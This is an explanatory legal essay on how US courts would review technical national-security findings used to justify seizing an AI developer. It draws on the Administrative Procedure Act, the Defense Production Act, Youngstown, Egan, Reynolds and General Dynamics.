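# Judicial review of technical national-security findings used to justify seizing an AI lab

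## What a court would be asked to decide

Judicial review is a court's power to decide whether a government act is lawful. In the United States it extends to acts that officials defend on national security grounds, though judges are more cautious in those cases. Seizing an AI developer would be one such act, though no American government has yet attempted it. Officials would issue an order taking control of the company's model weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine how a model behaves), its computers or its management. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a question that was mostly confined to AI safety circles and classified policy discussions until early 2026, when a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, brought it to public attention.

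A seizure would probably begin with a cabinet secretary signing a determination that a company's newest model can walk an amateur through building a biological weapon, that this ability exceeds the threshold for the secretary's emergency powers, and that federal officers will therefore take control of the weights and the data center. The public version would run to two pages, and the test results would stay classified. By the next morning, the company's lawyers would be asking a judge to suspend the order.

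Lawyers call the condition for using a legal power its statutory trigger. In this example the trigger is a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability, and the official claim that the model has crossed it is a technical finding. "The model is dangerous" looks like a single claim, but a judge would have to take it apart into five questions:

1. What do the statute's words mean? If the law speaks of a model "capable of" causing mass casualties, somebody has to decide whether that covers a model that can do so only with its safeguards stripped out, or only in the hands of a trained biologist.
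2. What did the testers measure? They ran some version of the model on some set of tasks, a certain number of times, and compared the results with something.
3. What harm do officials predict from the measurement? A score is a fact about a test. An attack is a forecast about people who might one day use the model.
4. Is control of the company necessary, or would something milder do, such as a delayed release or a guard on the weights?
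5. Did the company get a fair process, and is the stated reason the real one?

Judges treat these questions differently. They decide for themselves what a statute means, all the more so since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* ended the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. They will check a measurement against the documents that support it. They are most reluctant to overturn a forecast, especially one about security. Whether they consider milder alternatives depends a good deal on whether Congress made necessity a condition of the power. They are used to judging whether a process was fair, but they rarely inquire into an official's true motives and are uncomfortable doing so. Each precedent therefore has to be read for the question it decided. A ruling that upheld a prediction of harm is poor authority for a case about a misread statute,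 and a court that threw out an order for lack of notice may have had no view on the danger.

### The ordinary rules

Most challenges to federal action are brought under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA). Under its main provisions, which Laura Donohue (2026) sets out in *The National Security Administrative State*, courts must set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion," contrary to a constitutional right, beyond the agency's statutory authority, or taken without the procedure the law requires.

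Courts would ordinarily apply arbitrary-and-capricious review, which the Supreme Court explained in *State Farm*, a 1983 case about car safety. An agency fails this test if it relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence in front of it, or made a decision too implausible to be attributed to expertise. A judge could spot some of these failures in a technical finding without training in machine learning. For example, the determination would ignore an important aspect of the problem if it never mentioned that the evaluators had tested a version of the model without its safeguards. Its explanation would run counter to the evidence if the evaluators' report called the results inconclusive but the secretary wrote that the model "has demonstrated" the ability.

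A related test, substantial evidence, applies when an agency has decided after a formal hearing or when a statute specifies that test. It requires enough evidence that a reasonable person might accept it as adequate to support the conclusion. This is a lower standard than the balance of probabilities, and a judge who would have reached a different conclusion may still have to uphold the finding.

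Under either test, the judge normally looks only at the administrative record, meaning the material the agency had before it when it decided. If officials seize a lab without warning, the company will have had no chance to add its own evaluations, and the court will review a record that only the government assembled. The company can object that this was unfair or that the record is missing something obvious, but it ordinarily cannot reargue the technical question with new testimony from its chief scientist.

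Kendall McPherson (2026) explains in *The Limits of Deference* that a challenger must make a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before a court will admit evidence from outside the record, order limited disclosure of documents or hold a hearing. A challenger can make that showing by pointing to unexplained departures from settled practice, contradictions within the record, or public remarks by officials that conflict with the official reason. If the judge concludes that the stated reason is a pretext, the court will set the action aside as arbitrary.

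These rules still apply when the government cites national security. In December 2025 the Interior Department ordered five offshore wind projects to stop work for "reasons of national security," and the developers complained that the department cited only classified information. Judges issued preliminary injunctions in all five cases, and the projects are going ahead. Preliminary injunctions are early rulings about who is likely to win, and McPherson notes that few courts have yet ruled on such claims and that no clear standard exists for judging a security rationale that looks insincere.

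Process claims have had some success too. In 2014 a federal court in Oregon held that the government's procedure for people on the No Fly List violated both the APA and the Constitution, because the evidentiary bar for listing was low and those listed had no meaningful way to respond. The government then adopted a new procedure, under which people receive a letter confirming their status and, on request, the criteria for their listing and a summary of the evidence so far as security allows. Donohue reports that appeals courts have since found this procedure sufficient. The litigation led to a better procedure, but the judges did not decide who was dangerous.

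### Whose signature, and when the courthouse is closed

The scope of review depends partly on who signs the order. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an "agency," so the President's own acts are not subject to APA review. Courts can still ask whether a presidential order violates the Constitution, as they did when President Truman took over the steel mills in 1952, but they cannot ask whether it was an abuse of discretion under the APA. Donohue notes that lower courts confine this immunity to cases in which the President has final legal responsibility for the last step that affects the parties. A seizure that a cabinet secretary carries out under delegated power would therefore probably face full APA review, while the same seizure ordered by the President might not, and government lawyers would draft the order with that difference in mind.

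The APA also does not cover "military authority exercised in the field in time of war," though that exception would be hard to apply to a data center in Virginia. It exempts military and foreign-affairs functions from the usual notice and hearing requirements, but this exemption does not remove court review. Donohue finds that judges have read the foreign-affairs part of it more and more narrowly.

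Congress can also bar judicial review by statute. One Pentagon procurement law provides that when officials limit disclosure of their determination, no action under that authority is reviewable "in any Federal court." *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that even this bar leaves gaps. An act wholly outside the statute (*ultra vires*) is not an act "under" it, so the bar doesn't apply. And under *Webster v. Doe* (1988), courts can still hear constitutional claims unless Congress has clearly excluded them. An AI company could claim that it lost its property without notice or a chance to respond, that the order punished it for its speech, or that the government took its property without just compensation. The last claim is the least useful to a company that wants its model back, because the usual remedy is money.

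### Powers that officials might try to stretch

No federal statute in force in early December 2026 authorizes the government to seize an AI developer because its model has crossed a capability threshold. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) reviewed existing statutes, from the Defense Production Act to the Atomic Energy Act, and concluded that even a robust system of oversight, which is far milder than seizure, would almost certainly need new legislation. The closest thing to a general seizure power is a section of the Military Selective Service Act that lets the President take possession of a plant if its owner refuses certain compulsory orders for the armed forces, regardless of how dangerous the plant's product might be.

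That leaves a government with powers built for other purposes, each of which requires a finding of its own.

Officials turn first to the Defense Production Act of 1950. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract terms against autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein 2026) analyzes Title I of the Act. The President may give government orders priority, which is routine. He may also compel a capable company to accept a contract, and may "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on such conditions as he deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. That allocation clause is the most likely basis for something close to control, since a data center is a facility and the wording on conditions is very broad. But presidents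 have barely used the clause since the Korean War, and it does not mention replacing a company's management. It is also unclear from the text whether the government can demand a product that the company does not make, such as a model retrained without its safeguards. Because the Act carries criminal penalties, Rozenshtein expects a company to comply under protest and ask for a restraining order within days.

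The findings required under Title I are a poor fit for an order to lock a model away because it is too dangerous. The basic finding is that the order is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense," which leaves a court little to test. An order controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market also requires findings that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting that market. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) treats these two additional findings as a condition on Title I generally. Both concern shortages, so an official trying to contain a dangerous model would be invoking a law that presumes the country needs more of the material.

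Determinations under the Act's Title III, which funds industrial expansion, show how thin such a finding can be. According to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026), an April 2026 determination declared natural gas capacity "critical to sustaining United States defense operations," and the Energy Department later cited it when it put $42 million toward a pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Funding a project provokes fewer lawsuits than taking over a company, so the use of such a sentence to justify funding doesn't show that a court would accept it in support of a seizure. Officials would still be in the habit of drafting findings this way.

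Title II of the Act once included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Most of the remaining Act is due to expire soon. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of the text for a stopgap funding law, moved the expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026. In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a renewal bill that would allow Title I orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency.

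The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 requires the President to declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The threat must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States, and the President can block only property in which a foreign country or national has some interest. Officials might point to a lab's foreign shareholders (Anthropic's investors include sovereign wealth funds from Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates) and to foreign spies who want the weights. That reading would be strained, because the danger in the finding comes from what an American model can do. The Act also allows confiscation only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and then only of foreign-owned property. Courts are unlikely to read the statute generously. In February 2026 the Supreme Court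 held that the Act's power to "regulate" importation does not include tariffs. Three justices also concluded that emergency laws are not exempt from the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear words from Congress before they find a power of vast economic or political importance.

The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists foreign-investment review among the permanent provisions that the Act's expiry date does not affect. This review lets the President block or unwind a deal that gives a foreign person control of an American business. The President must find credible evidence that the foreign person might act to impair national security, and must also find that other laws are inadequate. The statute bars courts from reviewing those findings. But the power applies only to transactions with foreign investors, so it does not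 cover a lab that built its own model with domestic money.

Finally, procurement exclusion takes away only a company's government business, so it is not a seizure, but the findings it requires look most like those a seizure law might contain. Under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, the Pentagon law with the bar on review, the Secretary of Defense must find in writing that excluding a supplier is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The underlying risk must be that an "adversary" could sabotage or subvert a military system. A parallel statute for the whole government adds 30 days' notice, a chance to respond, and review in the federal appeals court in Washington. When the Pentagon used these powers against Anthropic in 2026, two courts reached opposite results.

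### The case for leaving it to the executive

Government lawyers would first quote Justice Harry Blackmun's opinion in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan worked as a laborer at a base that refitted Trident nuclear submarines. He lost his job after the Navy denied him a security clearance because of past convictions, some of which he had not disclosed, and a history of drinking. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a tribunal for federal employees, but the Supreme Court held that the Board could not examine the reasons for the denial.

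Blackmun reasoned that a clearance decision predicts how someone may behave under circumstances nobody can foresee, and that such predictions belong to people with expertise in protecting secrets. He wrote that an "outside nonexpert body" cannot sensibly review the substance of such a prediction or determine "what constitutes an acceptable margin of error." The same argument seems to apply to an AI model. What strangers will do with a capable system is at least as hard to foresee as what Egan, a laborer, would do, and a judge is no better placed to say whether a 2 percent chance of catastrophe is tolerable. Secrecy strengthens the argument. In a 1948 airline case, the Court had already called it "intolerable" for judges without the relevant intelligence to overturn decisions that rested on it.

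Yet *Egan* applies less broadly than its language suggests. Nobody has a right to a clearance, as Blackmun stressed, whereas a company does have property rights in its weights and computers. The case concerned the President's power as commander in chief to control who sees the government's own secrets, and a private firm's model is not a government secret. Officials also grant a clearance only when it is "clearly consistent" with national security, so doubt favors refusal. Under a law that allowed seizure only of models above a stated threshold, doubt would count against seizure. And even in *Egan* the Board could still check the surrounding facts: whether the Navy had really denied the clearance, whether the job required one, and whether Egan could have moved to a post that did not. For a model, the comparable facts would be what the testers did and what they recorded. Someone else can also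 rerun an evaluation, unlike a judgment of character.

Justice Byron White, dissenting in *Egan* with two colleagues, accepted that the government has a compelling interest in guarding its secrets. But he objected that the civil service laws already offered a procedure that protected sensitive information without denying employees a hearing on the real reasons for their dismissal. The Supreme Court voiced a similar unease in 2017, when it warned that national security must not become a "talisman" for warding off inconvenient claims. A year later, in the travel ban case, the majority accepted the government's security rationale because some evidence supported it, over a dissent that called the rationale "window dressing." Both lines of authority are good law, so each side in a seizure case could cite one in its favor.

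Blackmun wrote that courts have been reluctant to intrude on military and security affairs "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise," and that exception is the most important limit on deference. Congress has sometimes used it. For example, judges must by statute set aside the Secretary of State's designation of a foreign terrorist organization if it lacks substantial support in the record or in classified information submitted to the court. No statute grants the government the power to seize an AI lab or requires judges to check the science behind a seizure.

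## The steel mills, 1952: a seizure struck down for lack of authority

President Harry Truman seized most of the American steel industry on April 8, 1952, without a statute authorizing it, and eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Lawyers for a seized AI lab would cite this case first. It would help them a great deal if no statute authorized the seizure, but much less if one did.

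The United States was then in the second year of the Korean War. The steelworkers' contracts expired at the end of 1951, and the union put off a strike while a federal wage board worked on the dispute. In March the board proposed terms, which the union accepted and the companies rejected. The union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9. A few hours before it was due to start, Truman ordered Charles Sawyer, the commerce secretary, to take possession of the mills and keep them running. Sawyer appointed each company's president as its operating manager for the United States, and the companies could go on paying dividends. But Sawyer could now set wages, and the companies went to court before he did.

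### The evidence for the emergency

Truman's order rested on a finding that a work stoppage "would immediately jeopardize and imperil our national defense." Officials backed it with sworn statements, collected in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Transcript of Record* (1952). Robert Lovett, the defense secretary, swore that a prolonged halt would be "catastrophic." Military goods were taking 84 percent of the country's superalloy steel and 32 percent of its stainless steel. Ammunition took 35 percent of one type of steel, and four-fifths of that ammunition was going to Korea. Henry Fowler, who ran the National Production Authority, estimated that the strike would cut the supply of iron and steel by about 90 percent. He said that one week without steel could mean losing a month's output of engines and turbines, and that eight weeks would paralyze production of nearly all weapons containing steel.

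A skeptical lawyer could have questioned these statements on several points. Manly Fleischmann, another production official, put the military's share of steel output at "better than 20%," while Fowler's tonnages for direct defense and atomic energy uses come to less than 15 percent, though the two men may have counted different things. Fowler also admitted that he lacked complete information on manufacturers' inventories, even though the whole forecast depended on how long factories could run on the steel they had. Lovett declined on security grounds to break the figures down by weapon. The officials swore all these statements after the seizure, so in an ordinary APA case today, a company would object that they cannot belong to the administrative record.

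The companies raised none of this. They argued that Truman had no power to seize the mills however badly the country needed steel.

### Fifty-five days

| Date (1952) | Days after the order | Event |
|---|---|---|
| April 8 | 0 | Truman signs the order and Sawyer takes possession |
| April 9 | 1 | A district judge refuses a temporary restraining order |
| April 24–25 | 16–17 | Judge David Pine hears the request for a preliminary injunction |
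| April 29 | 21 | Pine rules for the companies |
| April 30 | 22 | Pine's injunction issues, and the court of appeals stays it the same day |
| May 3 | 25 | The Supreme Court agrees to hear the case |
| May 12–13 | 34–35 | Argument |
| June 2 | 55 | The Supreme Court rules 6–3 for the companies |

The case moved very fast for a constitutional case, but the stay let the government keep the mills for nearly five weeks after a judge had found the seizure illegal. Owners can get steel mills back more or less intact after a seizure like that. At an AI lab, officials could copy the weights on the first day, and they would still know what they had learned even if a court later ruled against the seizure.

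The steelworkers walked out after the Supreme Court ruled and stayed out for 53 days, just short of Fowler's eight weeks. They settled on roughly the terms the union had proposed four months earlier.

### What the judges decided and what they left alone

Government lawyers told Judge Pine that the President's finding of an emergency was "not subject to judicial review." Pine was appalled by the breadth of the claim, but he did not review the finding. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (D.D.C. 1952), he held that neither the Constitution nor any statute authorized the seizure, and that no facts presented at a trial could change that conclusion. He then assumed the government's predictions were right and still concluded that a strike, with "all its awful results," would injure the public less than judicial acceptance of unlimited executive power.

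Pine did find one weakness in the forecast that he could see without expertise in steel. Disaster would follow only if the Taft-Hartley Act, the 1947 labor law that allowed an 80-day injunction against such strikes, failed and Congress then did nothing. Nobody had yet tried the Act, and Pine was unwilling to assume either failure. A judge could similarly ask whether the harm predicted from a dangerous model depends on every milder measure failing.

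Justice Hugo Black wrote even less about the emergency in his short majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). He held that the President's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Two statutes allowed the government to take property, but its lawyers conceded that Truman had not met their conditions, and they called the procedure in one, the Defense Production Act, too cumbersome for the crisis. Congress had also rejected a proposal to add a seizure power to the Taft-Hartley Act. Black found no such power in the Constitution either, because a commander in chief's authority over a theater of war does not extend to taking private property at home to keep a labor dispute from stopping production, a decision that belonged to lawmakers. He did not discuss Lovett's percentages, which had no bearing on whether the President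 had this authority.

### Jackson's three categories

All six justices in the majority wrote opinions, and later courts have relied on Robert Jackson's more than on Black's. Jackson thought presidential power depends on what Congress has done, and he described three situations, a grouping he admitted was somewhat oversimplified.

In Jackson's first category, Congress has authorized the act, and the President has all his own powers plus whatever Congress can delegate. Jackson's example was a seizure under an act of Congress, which he wrote would enjoy "the strongest of presumptions," with the burden of persuasion resting heavily on anyone who attacked it. If a statute let the commerce secretary take control of any model above a capability threshold, a seizure under it would belong in this category.

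The second situation is congressional silence. Jackson called it a "zone of twilight," in which the President and Congress may share authority or nobody is sure which of them has it. He expected the outcome of a case there to depend more on events than on legal theory. The seizure of a lab under no statute might fall into this zone, and a judge would then find it hard to avoid asking how dangerous the model was.

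In Jackson's third category, the President acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, and his power is "at its lowest ebb." Courts can uphold his action only if the Constitution gives him exclusive power over the matter. Jackson put the steel seizure in this category because Congress had passed laws on when and how the government could take over plants, and Truman had followed none of them.

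If the government seized an AI lab today, the company would argue that the seizure fell into the third category. Congress has set conditions for taking over a plant in the Military Selective Service Act and for confiscating property in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and seizing a domestic lab because its model is dangerous meets neither set. The government would reply that those laws deal with unfilled military orders and foreign enemies, and that Congress has never decided what to do about a dangerous model. The reply has some force. Truman clearly acted against Congress, because he wanted steel for the armed forces and the statutes he ignored were largely about supplying them. The conflict is less clear when officials want to restrict access to a model. The company's case would be stronger if Congress voted down a seizure clause in one of the AI bills now before it, much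 as the 1947 vote weakened Truman's.

### The dissent's case for acting first

Chief Justice Fred Vinson, in a dissent joined by two colleagues, began with the evidence the majority had passed over. Nobody had contradicted the officials' statements. Congress had ordered a vast rearmament program and a program to hold down prices. A strike would wreck rearmament, and avoiding one by granting the large price increase the companies wanted would wreck price control. The President has a constitutional duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed, and Vinson thought a temporary seizure was a reasonable way to keep both programs going until Congress could decide.

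Truman had also treated Congress as having the final say. He reported the seizure to Congress the next morning, wrote again twelve days later, and said that it could reject what he had done, but Congress did nothing. The Taft-Hartley procedure would have delayed a strike by at most 80 days, and Truman's use of the wage board had already delayed it by 99. Vinson added a long history of presidents acting first, from Lincoln's seizure of railroads and telegraph lines to Franklin Roosevelt's takeover of a California aircraft plant six months before Pearl Harbor. Robert Jackson, who had defended the aircraft plant seizure as attorney general, replied that a judge should not treat an advocate's statements as authority, even if the judge had been that advocate.

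Those seizures are weaker support than they appear, because few were challenged in court, and Pine had already said that repeating an unlawful act does not make it lawful. Jackson mainly answered that Congress can grant emergency powers quickly and often has, while letting presidents assume such powers for themselves invites abuse. He wrote that emergencies offer "a ready pretext for usurpation." Germany's Weimar constitution had let the president suspend basic rights in an emergency, and governments used that power more than 250 times in 13 years.

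The timing, however, would make Vinson's argument stronger for an AI model than it was for steel. Fowler put the worst effects of a strike weeks away, which left Congress time to pass a law. If someone is about to steal or publish the weights of a dangerous model, officials may have only hours. Two justices in the majority left open whether the President could seize property without a statute in a worse emergency. Harold Burton noted that the country did not face "imminent invasion or threatened attack" and declined to say what the President could do if it did. Tom Clark believed that where Congress had prescribed no procedure, the President's power depended on the gravity of the crisis. Counting the three dissenters, five of the nine justices did not rule out such a seizure.

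Government lawyers would say that a dangerous model is a worse emergency than the one in 1952. But the emergency would then be the source of the power, so the company could demand proof of it. Vinson assumed, without deciding, that courts may examine the basis for a President's finding that an emergency exists. Judges took up that question again in the 2025 disputes over National Guard deployments. Vinson also quoted an 1872 decision about army quartermasters who took three river steamers, in which the Court said that the emergency "must be shown to exist before the taking can be justified."

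### Money afterwards

The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. Vinson was therefore less concerned about the mill owners, since they could recover their losses later. Black and Pine doubted that they could. Under older decisions, an officer who takes property without legal authority may not be acting for the government, so the government may owe the owner nothing. Black gave this doubt as one reason to rule at once, along with the difficulty of measuring the harm a seizure does to a going business. Justice William Douglas reasoned that only Congress can raise the money to pay for a seizure, so only Congress can authorize one or ratify it afterwards.

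*United States v. Pewee Coal Co., Inc.* (1951) shows how little an owner may recover even when nobody disputes that the seizure was lawful. The government took over the company's mine on May 1, 1943, to head off a national miners' strike, and held it until October 12. The U.S. Supreme Court put the operating loss at $36,128.96. The company received $2,241.26, about 6 percent, which covered only the wage increases a federal board had ordered. The justices upheld that award by a single vote, almost eight years after the seizure began.

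An AI developer would have more trouble than a coal company, because coal is worth about as much after five months of government control as before, while a leading model can lose much of its value in that time as competitors release better ones. The compensation owed might still make officials hesitate before seizing a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But a court deciding compensation would assess what the owner lost and would not need to decide whether the model was dangerous.

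### Seizures with a statute behind them

Truman's order was less unusual than it now sounds. During the Second World War, the government seized companies in labor disputes more than four dozen times, according to Lawfare. From June 1943 it had a statute for this purpose, the War Labor Disputes Act. *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (1945), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, reproduces the Act's seizure clause, and a law on dangerous AI models might be structured similarly. The President could take a plant, mine or facility equipped for "manufacture, production, or mining" if he found, after investigation, that a labor dispute had interrupted its operation, that the interruption would unduly impede the war effort, and that seizure was necessary to keep it running.

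Montgomery Ward was a department store and mail-order company with about 30 million customers. After it refused to obey the War Labor Board, the federal body that settled wartime labor disputes, the government seized its properties in Chicago in April 1944 and in several cities that December. In one order, Roosevelt repeated the statute's required findings almost word for word. It was debatable whether a labor dispute at a mail-order company threatened the war effort, and Montgomery Ward argued that it did not.

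Judge Philip Sullivan decided the case on a different point. The statute covered production, Montgomery Ward was a retailer, and after consulting several dictionaries he concluded that selling is not producing. He also found that the president had no inherent power to make the seizure. He ruled for the company in January 1945, but the government kept the properties during the appeal, and the court of appeals then upheld the seizure under the statute. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (1945) records that both sides relied on written statements and that no witness testified. That November, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Montgomery Ward & Co., Inc. v. U.S* (1945) vacated the appeals court's judgment and ordered the case dismissed as moot. An earlier suit over the April seizure had ended when the government returned the property before the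 judge could rule.

A lab seized under a statute could copy Sullivan's approach. If the law covered models that a company had "deployed," the company's lawyers could argue that it did not cover a model still in testing. *Youngstown* would otherwise give the company little help. Black said that Congress's power to authorize the taking of private property was "beyond question," and a seizure that Congress has authorized gets Jackson's strongest presumption of validity. If the law allowed seizure whenever the secretary found that a model could help an amateur build a biological weapon, the company's real complaint would be that the finding was wrong. The *Youngstown* majority never examined such a finding. To challenge the evidence, the company would have to rely on the APA or on any judicial review the statute provided.

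## Reynolds and General Dynamics: when the evidence is a state secret

A company that challenged the finding behind a seizure would ask to see the test results, and the government might refuse to release them. The state secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit when disclosure would endanger national security. The modern rules for the privilege come from the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), which Chief Justice Vinson wrote nine months after his dissent in the steel case.

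In October 1948 a B-29 bomber took off to test secret electronic equipment with four civilian observers aboard. An engine caught fire, and the plane crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing three of the observers and six of the crew. The observers' widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members. The Air Force refused, and it refused again when the trial judge ordered it to produce the papers so that the court could decide whether they were secret. The judge then treated negligence as proved and awarded damages. An appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed.

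### How the privilege works

Only the government can claim the state secrets privilege or give it up. The head of the department that has "control over the matter" must personally consider the matter and then make a formal claim. A cabinet secretary who signed the lawyers' draft without looking at the evaluation would not meet that requirement, though a company would have trouble proving that this had happened.

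The judge then asks whether there is a "reasonable danger" that producing the evidence would expose military matters that ought to stay secret. Vinson didn't want an official's word to be enough, because the executive would then control the evidence in cases against itself. But he also thought that judges who always insisted on reading everything might expose what the privilege is meant to protect. So a judge who can see the danger from the circumstances should accept the claim without reading the document, even in private. In *Reynolds*, a military plane carrying secret equipment had crashed while the country was rearming. Vinson thought a report on the crash might well mention the equipment, and he upheld the claim although no judge had read the report.

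The more the government's opponent needs the evidence, the more carefully the judge must examine the claim of secrecy, but no need is strong enough to force disclosure of a real military secret. The widows had not accepted the Air Force's offer to let them question the surviving crew, at no cost, about anything that was not classified, and Vinson held this against them.

If the claim of privilege succeeds, the evidence is excluded and the case goes on without it. The widows could still try to prove negligence from the crew's testimony. In a criminal case, by contrast, if the government withholds secrets that the accused needs for a defense, it has to drop the prosecution. The widows asked for a similar rule, but Vinson replied that the government had not started their case and was only a defendant in it.

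A seized AI lab could object to that reply, since it would be the plaintiff only because the government had already seized it. If officials instead prosecuted the lab's executives for defying an order under the Defense Production Act, the criminal rule would apply, and the government might lose its case by keeping the test results secret.

### What the accident report contained

The widows settled for 75 percent of the original award. In 2000 Judith Palya Loether, the daughter of one of the dead engineers, learned on the internet that the Air Force had declassified its accident records, and ordered the ones on the crash. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the records mentioned secret electronic gear without giving details and otherwise described the negligence that caused the accident. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch later wrote that the report held no state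 secrets, "only convincing proof of governmental negligence," in his dissent in *United States v. Husayn* (2022), better known as *Zubaydah*.

The families went back to court to recover the missing quarter, arguing that officials had deceived the judges. The Third Circuit rejected the claim in *Herring v. United States* (2005). To reopen a judgment for fraud on the court, the families had to show that an officer of the court had intentionally committed a fraud that was aimed at the court itself and actually deceived it. This required them to show perjury, though perjury alone would not have been enough.

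The decision depended on what the word "its" referred to. The Air Force secretary had sworn that the plane carried confidential equipment and that disclosing "its mission or information concerning its operation or performance" would be harmful. The families took "its" to mean the equipment, which the report barely described. The judges thought the word more naturally meant the airplane, and noted that the widows' own brief to the Supreme Court had read it that way. On that reading, the claim covered the workings of the B-29, and because the secretary's statement could be read as true, the judges found no perjury.

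The report also named the electronics squadron and stated that the mission needed a bomber that could fly at 20,000 feet or higher. The Third Circuit did not decide whether those details were sensitive but noted that nobody can be sure what would have interested a Soviet spy fifty years earlier.

*Herring* is therefore poor evidence that the original claim was justified, because the judges found only that there was no proof the secretary had lied. A broadly worded claim is hard to disprove later, and an AI company might face one covering "the model's capabilities and the methods used to evaluate them." If the evaluation turned out years later to be flimsy, the company would probably be too late. Its best chance would be to persuade the judge to read the evaluation during the case. The constitutional scholar Louis Fisher, whose book on *Reynolds* the Federation of American Scientists described,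 argues that the Supreme Court could have had the accident report read in private.

### A stealth aircraft that nobody could put on trial

Sometimes so much of the evidence is secret that a court cannot reliably decide the case without it. In 1988 the Navy hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas, which later became part of Boeing, to develop the A-12, a stealth aircraft for carriers, at a fixed price of $4.8 billion. By the end of 1990 the companies were almost two years late and spending at least $120 million a month. The Navy ended the contract for default in January 1991 and demanded back about $1.35 billion of what it had paid.

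The companies sued, arguing that the government had caused their problems by withholding what it knew about building stealth aircraft. This defense can excuse a contractor's default if officials withheld vital information that was hard to find elsewhere. But to prove it, the companies had to show what the Air Force had learned from the B-2 and the F-117A, two of the country's most closely guarded programs.

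The government tried to make a trial possible by giving ten members of the companies' legal team access to secret information about both aircraft, and four of them could see even the most sensitive parts. In March 1993, a former Navy official answering questions from both sides revealed secrets that neither legal team was cleared to know. Copies of the testimony circulated widely, and lawyers quoted it in public court filings for a month before security officials noticed. Another witness revealed more secrets that July. An Air Force secretary warned that even innocuous questions were now too risky, and the judge stopped all inquiry into what the government had known. The judge thought any ruling "would be a sham" with so many important facts hidden, even though both sides could have made a persuasive argument from unclassified evidence.

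The trial court still held the companies in default, even though their main defense had been ruled out. When the case reached the Supreme Court, Justice Elena Kagan remarked that the government wins, heads or tails, according to *High Court Hears Oral Argument in State Secrets Privilege Case* (Donohue, 2011).

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ended this arrangement in *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011). Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that a claim and the defense to it together determine whether a court should grant relief. If secrets prevent a court from judging a plausible defense, the court should not enforce the claim and should leave both sides where they stood on the day the suit was filed. The government argued that the companies were already in default on that day. Scalia answered that the parties' positions depended on who held the money and property, regardless of what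 a contracting officer had declared.

The companies therefore kept the $1.35 billion. They could not recover the $1.2 billion they had spent beyond the Navy's payments, though the trial court had once awarded them that amount. Scalia called the result "rough, very rough, equity." The decision came twenty years after the Navy canceled the plane.

### If the government already holds the weights

Under the A-12 rule, the outcome can depend on who has the property when the lawsuit begins. If the government asked a court to order a lab to surrender its weights while withholding evidence the lab needed for its defense, the rule would leave the weights with the lab. After a seizure, it would leave them with the government. Officials who expected the case to depend on secrets would therefore have a reason to seize the weights before going to court, and a company that learned of the order in advance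 would have a reason to sue before the seizure.

The company has good arguments against extending the rule this far. Scalia relied on the courts' power to devise remedies for government contracts, and he noted that contractors can protect themselves in advance by negotiating when and how much the government pays. A lab that never agreed to a seizure had no chance to negotiate such terms, and its claims would rest on statutes and the Constitution. Scalia also expected later courts to refine the rule when the facts were significantly different. The rule might still govern a dispute over a lab's Pentagon contract, but that would not settle who should hold the weights.

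Scalia imagined the government suing a spy's estate for the return of money and then using secrecy to block the estate's defense. He called that "the height of injustice." A lab would argue that officials do much the same thing when they seize a company on secret evidence and then stop it from contesting that evidence. The government would answer that in Scalia's example it was asking a court for a judgment, whereas a seizure by executive order needs no judgment. The government's answer fits the opinion better. Congress could change this by requiring officials to obtain a court order before taking control of a lab, because the government would then be asking a court for relief.

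Scalia added in a footnote that when the privilege prevents a court from deciding one issue, the court can still decide the others. A judge could decide whether any statute authorizes the seizure of an AI lab, or whether the company received notice, without seeing classified test results. The privilege would harm the company most if Congress had passed a seizure law and the only dispute was whether the model had crossed the law's threshold.

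Technology owners have already lost cases because the government invoked the state secrets privilege. In one, the plaintiff accused the government of infringing a patent and copyrighted material for identification software, according to Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege*. A lab suing over seized weights would risk a similar outcome.

### What the lab knows and what the government knows

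The B-29 widows knew little about the airplane, and the A-12 contractors were trying to find out what the government knew. An AI developer would be much better informed because it built the model. It would have training records, its own safety tests, logs of how customers used the model, and engineers who could explain all of them, so on many points it would know more than the government's testers.

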